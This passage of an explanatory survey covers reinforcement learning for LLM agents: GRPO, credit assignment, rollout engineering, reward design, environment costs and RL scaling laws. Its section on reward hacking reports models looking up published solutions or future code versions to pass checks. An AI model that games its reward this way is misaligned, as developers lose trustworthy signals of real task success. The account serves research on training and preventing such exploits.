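If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. (The formula would divide zero by zero here, so implementations set the advantage to zero.) *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* rollouts contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a task the model solves 5% of the time, that chance is 34% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 32. Small groups therefore waste most of the computation spent on hard tasks. At a 70% success rate,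 even a group of 8 is mixed 94% of the time, so developers who drop such tasks presumably do so because the model learns more from harder ones.

The weight update uses the clipped objective, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. For each token the model wrote, the objective is:

min(*ρ* × *A*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

Here *ρ* is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. The clip function replaces any *ρ* outside the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε* with the nearer limit. Training raises the average of this quantity over the model's own tokens and ignores text from tools.

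Suppose *ε* = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. If the rollout succeeded, raising that probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the rollout failed, lowering it below 8% adds nothing. The limit only matters when a developer makes several updates from the same batch. Pu and colleagues make only one, so *ρ* is always 1, and the update pushes each token's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage.

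Developers have changed other parts of the formula. Cursor, which makes a code editor, explains in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) why it does not divide by the standard deviation. If all eight rollouts are correct and their rewards differ by a thousandth because of a minor penalty, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes that difference count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. GLM-5's agent training also subtracts only the mean.

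### Working out which actions helped

The same procedure works for a single mathematics answer, but in an agent task one reward has to cover many actions. In Pu and colleagues' main experiment, rollouts averaged 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens written by the model, and each rollout received a single reward of 0 or 1. GRPO gives all the model's tokens in a rollout the same advantage, including those that opened the wrong file. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

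GRPO does this statistically, by comparing many rollouts. In the leap-year example, suppose the agent opens an irrelevant file in one of the two successes and three of the six failures. The pushes cancel out because 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is zero, apart from rounding. Suppose it runs the tests before editing in both successes but only two of the failures. The total push is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3, so the agent learns to do so more often. With only eight rollouts, a useless action can easily appear more often in the successes by chance. A longer task has more actions to evaluate, and each rollout takes more compute, so the developer can run fewer of them.

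A developer can also reward individual steps or partial results, which gives the model feedback even when every attempt fails. But a step that looks like progress may not help complete the task, and the model can learn to collect the partial rewards without finishing it.

Another option is a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from the record so far. If the prediction rises from 30% to 60% when the agent finds the faulty line, that action gets the credit. The critic adds computation and must be trained alongside the agent. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average score to estimate what the model would normally achieve. But a group requires several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that complex or live settings often allow only one. Training then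 needs another estimate of the expected score, such as a critic's.

### Slow rollouts and limited context

Agents spend a lot of time waiting for tools and writing long records. In *PEARL* (2026), an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench spent 81.8% of its running time producing rollouts, even though this step had four times as many chips as the weight updates. Rollouts also vary greatly in length. The coding experiments in *Li²SAO* (2026) allowed up to 300 turns and one hour per rollout. If every update waits for the slowest rollout, most of the chips sit idle.

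Many developers therefore train asynchronously, with some chips producing rollouts continuously while others update the weights. The drawback is stale data, because a rollout that started an hour ago came partly from an older version of the model. GLM-5's developers record which versions produced each rollout and discard it if the oldest is too far behind the current one. They also ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. Cursor loads new weights in the middle of a rollout so that the later tokens come from a recent version.

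According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch biases the model toward shorter answers, because short rollouts are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek instead saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the last saved token.

A long rollout may not fit in the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that developers have begun to include compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, in training. At Cursor, the model writes its own summaries, and the final reward applies to everything it wrote during the rollout, including those summaries. A summary that omits an important error message tends to appear in failed rollouts, so training makes such summaries less likely.

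Some evidence suggests that training a model with compaction improves its summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) compares a model trained with compaction to one trained without it, with both using compaction during the test. On 79 software tasks, a language model rated the first model's summaries 3.52 out of 5 and the second's 3.30. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement could be tiny. The share of summaries scoring 2 or less was 11.9% for the first model and 22.2% for the second.

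### When to lengthen the rollouts

Long rollouts cause problems early in training, when the model is still bad at the task. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models without demonstrations in five settings: using websites, answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in a text game, moving around a grid world, and running simulated science experiments. On the search questions, a limit of 10 turns per rollout gave faster progress at first than a limit of 5, but performance soon collapsed. With 5 turns, training was stable but levelled off. Their solution, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it in stages.

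| Success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with a rising turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (WebArena) | 10% | 22% | 26% |
| Search questions | 19% | 34% | 38% |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 42% | 89% | 91% |

RL produced large gains, especially in simulated worlds with clear rules. On the science experiments, the score rose from 1.5 to 50.5. The benefit of raising the turn limit during training is less certain. Xi and colleagues call it consistent, but the WebArena scores imply a test of about 50 tasks, so the improvement from 22% with ordinary RL to 26% is a difference of two tasks. The paper also reports ordinary RL's WebArena score as 16% in the text but 22% in the table. The collapse at 10 turns is better evidence that long early rollouts can do harm, though it comes from one setting and two fixed limits.

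### Demonstrations and partial credit

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies five parts of the training one at a time: the reward, the model's size, the training tasks, the algorithm, and the reliability of the tools. It tests agents on TravelPlanner, where an agent searches a local database of flights, restaurants and accommodation and writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint, including common-sense rules and the traveller's budget and preferences.

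The team had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a stronger model than the ones it planned to train, attempt 5,000 travel requests, and kept 1,198 successful attempts, which averaged 9.2 tool calls. It trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate these attempts, then used RL on 1,000 other requests, with groups of eight rollouts. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
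|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrations only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| RL, reward for complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| RL, reward for each full set of constraints | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| RL, partial credit for every constraint | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| RL, partial credit first, complete success later | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The first two rows show why demonstrations were useful. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so a reward for complete success would have given the model almost nothing to learn from. After the demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded about a fifth of the time. Xi and colleagues, and Pu and colleagues, did not need demonstrations because their starting models already succeeded often enough, or could at least succeed occasionally by exploring.

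Wu and colleagues conclude that the best reward depends on the model's size, and that a reward for complete success alone is never the best choice. The first conclusion has some support, since the staged reward did best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest. The second has weaker support, because the reward for complete success trailed the best alternative by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 percentage points, while the choice of 1,000 test requests alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. All of these differences are small compared with the gain from using RL at all.

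The mix of tasks mattered more. The 3-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 25.9% when trained only on hard requests, 45.3% when trained only on easy ones, and 49.9% when trained on a mixture. With only hard requests, successes were so rare that the model did not even learn the common-sense rules.

Algorithms more complicated than GRPO helped only the smallest model. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 30.1%, while two alternatives each scored about 37%. One filters out groups of attempts that lack useful differences, and the other explores more at uncertain points. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO scored 62.8% and both alternatives scored about 58%, and the exploring method used nearly 50% more chip time. Wu and colleagues tested no larger models and studied only one kind of task, so their recommendations may not apply to frontier models.

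### A simple loop with many rollouts

Pu and colleagues argue that other researchers turned to partial credit, demonstrations and elaborate scaffolds because they had sampled too few rollouts. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps. The agent writes Python code to carry out requests, and tests then check whether the apps' data ended up in the right state.

The model trained on 90 tasks for 90 steps. At each step, it attempted every task 32 times, producing 2,880 rollouts, and the team then updated the weights once using the whole batch. The reward was 1 if all the tests passed and 0 otherwise. A small penalty based on KL divergence discouraged the model's predictions from moving too far from the original ones. The agent had up to 50 turns in training and 100 in the final test.

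At the 100-turn limit, the average success rate over four runs rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on the normal test, and from 19.7% to 66.1% on the harder test, which includes apps absent from training. The single run that the team submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% and 67.6% and ranked first in February 2026, but the four-run averages are better estimates of the agent's performance.

The team retrained the model with one change at a time to see which parts mattered. The table gives average scores on the normal test at the 50-turn limit.

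| Version | Success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% | – |
| Partial credit instead of success only | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Long rollouts count less per token | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| No tasks from the hardest tier | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates from each batch instead of one | 62.1% | −17.4 |

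The two largest differences are hard to interpret. The version with groups of 8 also had a quarter as many rollouts in total, so the result doesn't show whether larger groups are better than using the same computation for more tasks or more steps. Pu and colleagues call that comparison the most important remaining check. Making two updates from each batch means the second uses slightly stale data, but it also doubles the number of updates and halves the data used for each. The team trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

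The two studies' results on partial credit conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Partial credit lowered the score of Pu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model by 1.8 points and raised that of Wu and colleagues' largest model by 1.9 points, but neither difference is clearly larger than the noise. Their results on hard tasks are also compatible, since hard tasks helped when the training also included easier ones.

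The same principles worked on real software. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 repair tasks, excluding every project that appears in the test, SWE-bench Verified. The model's success rate on the test rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. Because the scaffold and the limits on turns and context stayed the same, this is good evidence that RL alone can produce a large improvement, at least in small models and on tasks with automatic checks.

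### What developers disclose about larger models

According to their technical reports, developers use the same basic method on much larger models, with additional training stages. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. It first continued pretraining the model on a large body of text, mostly code, then used RL in the same scaffold its customers use. No task appears twice during RL, and later stages favour harder tasks. The reward includes a penalty for time and effort that rises steeply at first and then levels off, so the model answers easy requests quickly but can still work for a long time on hard ones.

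For V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek instead trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, first on demonstrations and then with GRPO. It then trained a single model to match the predictions of more than ten of these specialists on text the single model had written. For tasks without a simple check, the model judges attempts against written criteria, and RL also trains it to judge. DeepSeek's system can run hundreds of thousands of separate environments at once, and its training software supports RL on records of a million tokens.

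These reports show what developers do, but they are poor evidence of how much RL contributes. Composer 2's final score reflects the combined effect of Kimi K2.5, the extra pretraining and the RL. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by the same short stage of demonstrations and an identical RL run. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards during it. A more successful RL run can therefore be the result of better pretraining.

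### How reward hacking arises

RL reinforces any behavior that earns the reward, including exploiting loopholes. In software tasks, Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen models search for a published solution or open later versions of the project that already contained the fix. If a model finds a loophole by chance in one rollout, the checker gives that rollout a 1, and the update makes the same actions more likely. The next group may then contain several rollouts that use the loophole.

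GRPO makes loopholes most damaging on tasks that the model can't yet solve, because it gives a rare success a larger advantage than a common one. If 31 honest attempts fail and one attempt succeeds by cheating, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +5.57, compared with only +1 for each success in a group where half of the attempts succeed honestly.

Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes many rounds of revision. GLM-5's developers have an agent revise their command-line tasks, partly to remove shortcuts. For general tasks, they combine fixed rules with two kinds of learned judge because each has different weaknesses. A model can exploit superficial patterns that one kind of judge scores highly, while the other kind is harder to exploit but scores less consistently.

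Training can also produce odd behaviour that the reward does not discourage. Cursor found that Composer 2 began to write long chains of thought in code comments, and at one point used no tool except the terminal. The company now watches for such habits and adds rewards or penalties when they appear.

### Faulty checks and unstable training

A checker can also reject good work. If the environment crashes just after the agent fixes a bug, the rollout scores 0 and training discourages the actions that solved the problem. GLM-5's developers record why each rollout failed and remove those that crashed for reasons unrelated to the model. Pu and colleagues do the same, but still count a crash as a failure if the agent caused it, for example by writing an endless loop.

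The reliability of the training environment can affect results as much as the algorithm does. Training runs levelled off at about 47% before Pu and colleagues stabilised their AppWorld server, and comparable runs reached 73–74% afterwards. The team cannot tell how much of the gain came from fairer scores and how much from losing fewer rollouts. Wu and colleagues tested tool failures by making a random share of tool calls return an error during training. Error rates of up to 5% did little harm, but at 10% training became slower and less stable, and the success rate in an error-free test dropped clearly.

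Even with a correct checker, the model can become too repetitive to learn. Entropy measures how varied its choices are. When Pu and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, entropy collapsed after about step 70, and the score on a separate set of tasks stopped at 81.6%, compared with 87.3% with the penalty. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) also reports that its comparison methods for command-line agents showed collapsing entropy, sudden shifts in the model or stalled rewards, and that training was more stable when individual actions received credit.

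There is no agreed remedy. Wu and colleagues left the penalty out to encourage exploration. Pu and colleagues think it matters most when training repeats the same few tasks many times, but Cursor uses the penalty even though its training never repeats a task.

Small engineering details can also ruin a run. GLM-5 selects which earlier tokens to use when processing each new one. When the selection software could choose slightly different tokens for the same input, performance fell drastically after only a few RL steps. Switching to a slower routine that always makes the same selection solved the problem. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that RL cannot teach a task.

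### The cost and supply of environments

Good environments are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Developers spend much more on computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026.

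The computation used to train an agent on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens per rollout and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. At that cost, spending a few hundred dollars more to fix a faulty task would be worthwhile. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length and price, and Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion because it sells environments. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run, which used a small model and short rollouts, took about 2,690 chip-hours for 90 tasks, or about 30 per task. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $60 per task.

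The interviewees said that money does not remove the bottleneck. Companies can find experts to write tasks, but checking the work and managing a growing number of contractors are hard. One researcher complained about buggy website copies that people had quickly generated with AI. GLM-5's automated methods can produce software tasks by the thousand, but they rely on existing tests or tests that a model can write, so they would be harder to apply to work such as designing a product.

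### Can RL work on very long tasks?

In mid-2025, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted that this method would extend to very long tasks. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he noted that models then wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training, while the proposed next generation of tasks would need 1 million to 100 million. A single reward would have to guide all of those tokens, and rollouts would take so long that much of the data would be stale. RL also needs many attempts at similar problems, which is impractical if each attempt takes days or involves a physical experiment.

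Lambert also suggested another explanation for agents' existing ability to do long tasks, such as OpenAI's Deep Research writing millions of tokens per query. RL may have made the model more reliable at individual searches and steps, with prompts and a longer running time accounting for the rest of its ability. If so, an agent's success on long tasks does not show that anyone trained it on tasks of that length.

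Lambert was only slightly pessimistic. Researchers had once expected mathematics and coding to need rewards for every step of reasoning, but simpler methods with only a final reward worked better, and Lambert thought the same could happen with longer tasks.

Later results partly resolve this doubt. GLM-5 and Composer 2 show that large-scale training can work with somewhat stale data. Pu and colleagues show that one final reward can teach a model to complete tasks of about 40 turns, but their rollouts averaged only 11,000 tokens, at the bottom of the range that Lambert considered normal in 2025. *KLong* (2026) goes further, with an agent that reproduces machine-learning research papers, which includes reading the paper, writing the code and running slow experiments. Performance rose steadily during RL, and versions trained on longer horizons did better. But the training began with demonstrations,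 and a language model assigned rewards using a list of criteria, so the result does not show that a single pass-or-fail reward would have been enough.

DeepSeek-V4's support for million-token records reaches the lower end of Lambert's range. This software support does not show that credit assignment works at that length, and neither DeepSeek's report nor Cursor's compares training on long tasks with the same amount of training on shorter pieces. Lambert's alternative explanation therefore remains plausible for the longest tasks. Recent agents can finish work that takes a person a week, but they may have learned to do so largely from much shorter tasks.

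## Estimating what more reinforcement learning compute buys

A developer has to decide how much to spend on an RL run before knowing how good the model will become. One way to estimate this is to train for a while, fit a curve to the scores so far, and extend it to more compute. Researchers call this relationship between compute and scores a scaling law. Pretraining has had scaling laws since 2020, but the first large study of them for RL on language models, by Khatri and colleagues, came in October 2025.

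### Fitting and extending a curve

Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and describe a run with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours, and *R*₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. *M* is the midpoint, the amount of compute at which the pass rate is halfway from *R*₀ to *A*. The exponent *B* sets how steeply the pass rate rises around the midpoint.

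The table gives pass rates at two exponents for a hypothetical run that starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, exponent 1 | Pass rate, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 40,000 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 400,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With an exponent of 1, going from 4,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate by more than 0.16. The next tenfold increase takes another 360,000 GPU-hours and adds less than 0.04. With an exponent of 2, the model is almost at its ceiling after 40,000 GPU-hours. The midpoint and exponent determine only how fast a run approaches its ceiling, which is the highest pass rate it can reach.

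To fit the curve, the team set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each one 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one data point. The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise quickly and irregularly. They then tried many combinations of ceiling and midpoint, found the best exponent for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They continued the run to see whether the scores followed the extended curve.

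In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, which gave a predicted ceiling of 0.645. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores stayed close to the prediction, levelling off near 0.65. A power law, the usual shape for pretraining, did much worse on the same data. When the fit left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 instead lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74.

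This is good evidence that the method works for a stable run, but the forecast covered only one doubling of compute. The team also treats differences below 0.02 between fitted ceilings as noise, because the ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction when it repeated a shorter run three times.

### What raises the ceiling

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, much of that time to compare training methods. Some changes in method raised the best performance the model could reach, while others mainly affected how quickly it approached that limit.

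| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes | Higher ceiling |
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | Higher ceiling (0.61 instead of 0.52) |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each batch | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Higher ceiling; beat the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
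| Producing rollouts continuously instead of in separate rounds | Similar ceiling, reached much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little effect on either |

Training with longer answers or larger batches performs worse at first but overtakes the alternatives later, so a developer who compared the options in a short run would pick the wrong one. Fitting a curve to each run reduces this risk, but only if the runs are long enough to show the trend.

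Whether a choice affects the ceiling or the speed also depends on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same ceiling. Even the higher precision now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one.

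A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one combination of model, training data and method. In this study, more compute meant going over the same set of problems more times. When a run flattens out, the model has little left to gain from those problems with that method. The developer could still add new problems or start from a better base model, and either change would produce a different curve.

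### A straight line fits almost as well

Some researchers use a simpler formula, the log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. It cannot hold forever because the score would eventually pass 100%, but over a limited range it is hard to distinguish from a sigmoid. In the invented example with an exponent of 1, a log-linear law that matches the sigmoid at 4,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours stays within about 0.02 of it in between. At 400,000 GPU-hours, the log-linear law predicts 0.74, while the sigmoid gives 0.61.

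In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws on real training runs. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total.

Both laws fitted the first 200 steps very well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely, while the other model levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The earlier scores did not clearly show which would happen. Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. Forecasting benchmark scores was a harder test than the one Khatri and colleagues used, because they had fitted their curves to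 scores on unseen problems from the same collection as the training problems.

Cheng and colleagues also warn against treating fitted ceilings as real limits, and their coding results show why. The model trained on both subjects scored 36.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, at step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours but 38.0% when they counted training steps, so the estimated room for improvement was either about 12 points or about one. For the mathematics-only model on another benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed.

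The team's theory is that RL changes how often the model chooses each reasoning strategy. This implies that both formulas approximate only a limited part of training, and the theory gives no reason to trust either one at 100 times the compute.

### Does this apply to agents?

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Khatri and colleagues tested a mixture of mathematics and code, but left agent tasks to future work. One obstacle to studying agent tasks is the cost of RL. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues built 458,752 tasks in simulated apps. Each task had an automatic checker, so they could have used RL. But they trained 849 models on different selections of tasks and found RL too expensive to run for every selection, so they trained the models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts instead.

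The formula predicted results well for runs with up to 16 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. Its average error on a normalised score was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. Agent training can therefore be predictable over a wide range of compute, but these runs used imitation learning. In RL, the model produces its own training data, so an early failure to explore can affect all later training.

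He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, did run RL on agent tasks, including software repair, websites and apps. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of rollouts for each pairing of a task with an environment. Their measure of failure is the negative logarithm of the success rate, and they fitted a curve to the part of it that more data could remove. For an 8-billion-parameter model on software repair, their exponents imply the following:

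| What doubles | Reduction in the removable part of the loss |
|---|---|
| Environments | 24% |
| Tasks | 15% |
| Rollouts per pairing | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. Most of the benefit of new environments came from new settings, such as a different code project or website, rather than from new tools or rules within the same setting. When there were few environments, adding tasks achieved almost nothing. In one comparison, two runs with the same token count and training compute ended 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently.

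He and colleagues claim only that the order is reliable, and none of their models had more than 14 billion parameters. *Agent-World* (2026) gives similar evidence that new environments help. As the number of training environments rose from zero to almost 2,000, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and most of the large improvements came before 500 environments.

The total amount of RL compute is a poor predictor of how much an agent will improve unless the developer also says how it used that compute. Using ten times more compute to rerun familiar tasks should help much less than using it to train on unfamiliar software.

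Extra rollouts can still be worthwhile when the set of problems is fixed. *IsoCompute Playbook*, by Zhoujun Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test this on mathematics problems. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, groups of 512 rollouts did best at high compute, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems, larger groups helped the model find rare solutions. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld experiment left open whether larger groups are a better use of compute than more training steps. These results partly answer that question, since they show that larger groups can be better, but mainly once the budget is large.

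Research on RL outside language models gives another reason for caution. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to play two video games and made accurate forecasts for runs with 10 to 100 times more compute. They had to use an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often one outscores another, because the average game score did not rise smoothly enough to extrapolate. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue against assuming that every environment has a scaling law.

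### How much information a reward contains

Toby Ord, the University of Oxford researcher who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, makes two arguments that RL uses compute poorly. One, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), concerns information.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The next token is largely predictable from the text before it, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for a whole rollout.

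| Training | Information per token, at most |
|---|---|
| Most of pretraining | about 3 bits |
| RL with rollouts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| RL with rollouts of 1 million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

A reward provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate, failure is expected, and the average falls to 0.29 bits. The hard tasks that developers want for training therefore provide even less information per attempt, and longer tasks make the problem worse.

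Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to doing the task, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment is rarely relevant to anything. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per rollout.

In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run, the model's success rate more than doubled, even though the rewards for the 259,200 rollouts contained at most 259,200 bits of information, about 32 kilobytes. The model could already program, and the rewards only had to adjust how it used that ability.

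The argument alone also does not show that returns to RL will diminish. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to gain the same information, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic scale but rise just as steeply. Returns would diminish only if that ratio grew, as it would if developers kept moving to longer tasks with a single reward at the end.

Ord suspects that because RL provides so little information, models will improve on the kinds of task they train on and gain less elsewhere. That depends on how well RL transfers to other tasks, which the information count doesn't measure.

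### Comparing RL with inference compute

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One plots scores on the AIME mathematics contest against RL compute and the other against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. The score rises from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute, so the RL slope is roughly half as steep.

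At half the slope, the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by some factor helps about as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor, so ten times more RL compute helps about as much as three times more inference compute.

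Ord checks this against later models. OpenAI's graph of o1 and o3 during training shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and on a science test. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord uses the pattern being tested to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3.

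In Ord's view, RL helps mainly because it lets a model make good use of longer reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did only slightly better than its predecessor when both wrote answers of the same length. Most of its gain came from using about 30 times more tokens. A developer pays for RL once, but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agreed that more inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve. But it argued that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do with any amount of inference. For those tasks, there is no exchange rate between RL and inference.

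Epoch AI's main objection to the 10,000-fold figure is that the slopes behind it come from a few points on graphs with missing details. Better RL methods can also change those slopes. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as ordinary GRPO's, although at much lower compute than OpenAI uses. If the slope in OpenAI's graph doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000.

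Epoch AI also expects the high cost of long answers to be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

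Falling prices are a good answer to the worry that advanced abilities will stay expensive, but they do not show that performance improves more with added RL compute than Ord estimated. Prices for a given level of ability may also be falling more slowly than they seem to be, because small models trained to copy larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

The direction of Ord's estimate seems more reliable than its size. Several comparisons of OpenAI's models are consistent with a shallower slope for RL, but the best of them come from one company and one mathematics contest. No comparable public graph exists for long agent tasks.

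### Growth from a small base

Ord argues that reasoning models and agents improved quickly despite RL's inefficiency because RL started from a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times at little cost. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference* (2025) says that RL compute could initially grow by 10 or 100 times before total training compute doubled.

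The table shows the arithmetic, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row has ten times as much RL compute as the one before. If the log-linear law holds, each step brings the same gain, but the first requires almost no extra compute and the last requires nearly ten times the previous total.

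DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to its base model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute according to Khatri and colleagues. RL compute could therefore grow about 27-fold (1/0.0375) before it matched pretraining, and total training compute would not quite double. By Ord's rule, that growth would bring the same gain as about five times more inference compute. Another 27-fold increase in RL compute would bring the same gain again but would multiply total training compute by about 14.

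How much room RL compute has to grow depends on whether it is measured in calculations or GPU-hours. RL uses chips less fully than pretraining does, because producing rollouts leaves much of their capacity idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's maximum speed and pretraining 15–35%. RL's share of the calculations is therefore probably smaller than its share of GPU-hours. GPU-hours are the more useful measure for a developer's budget.

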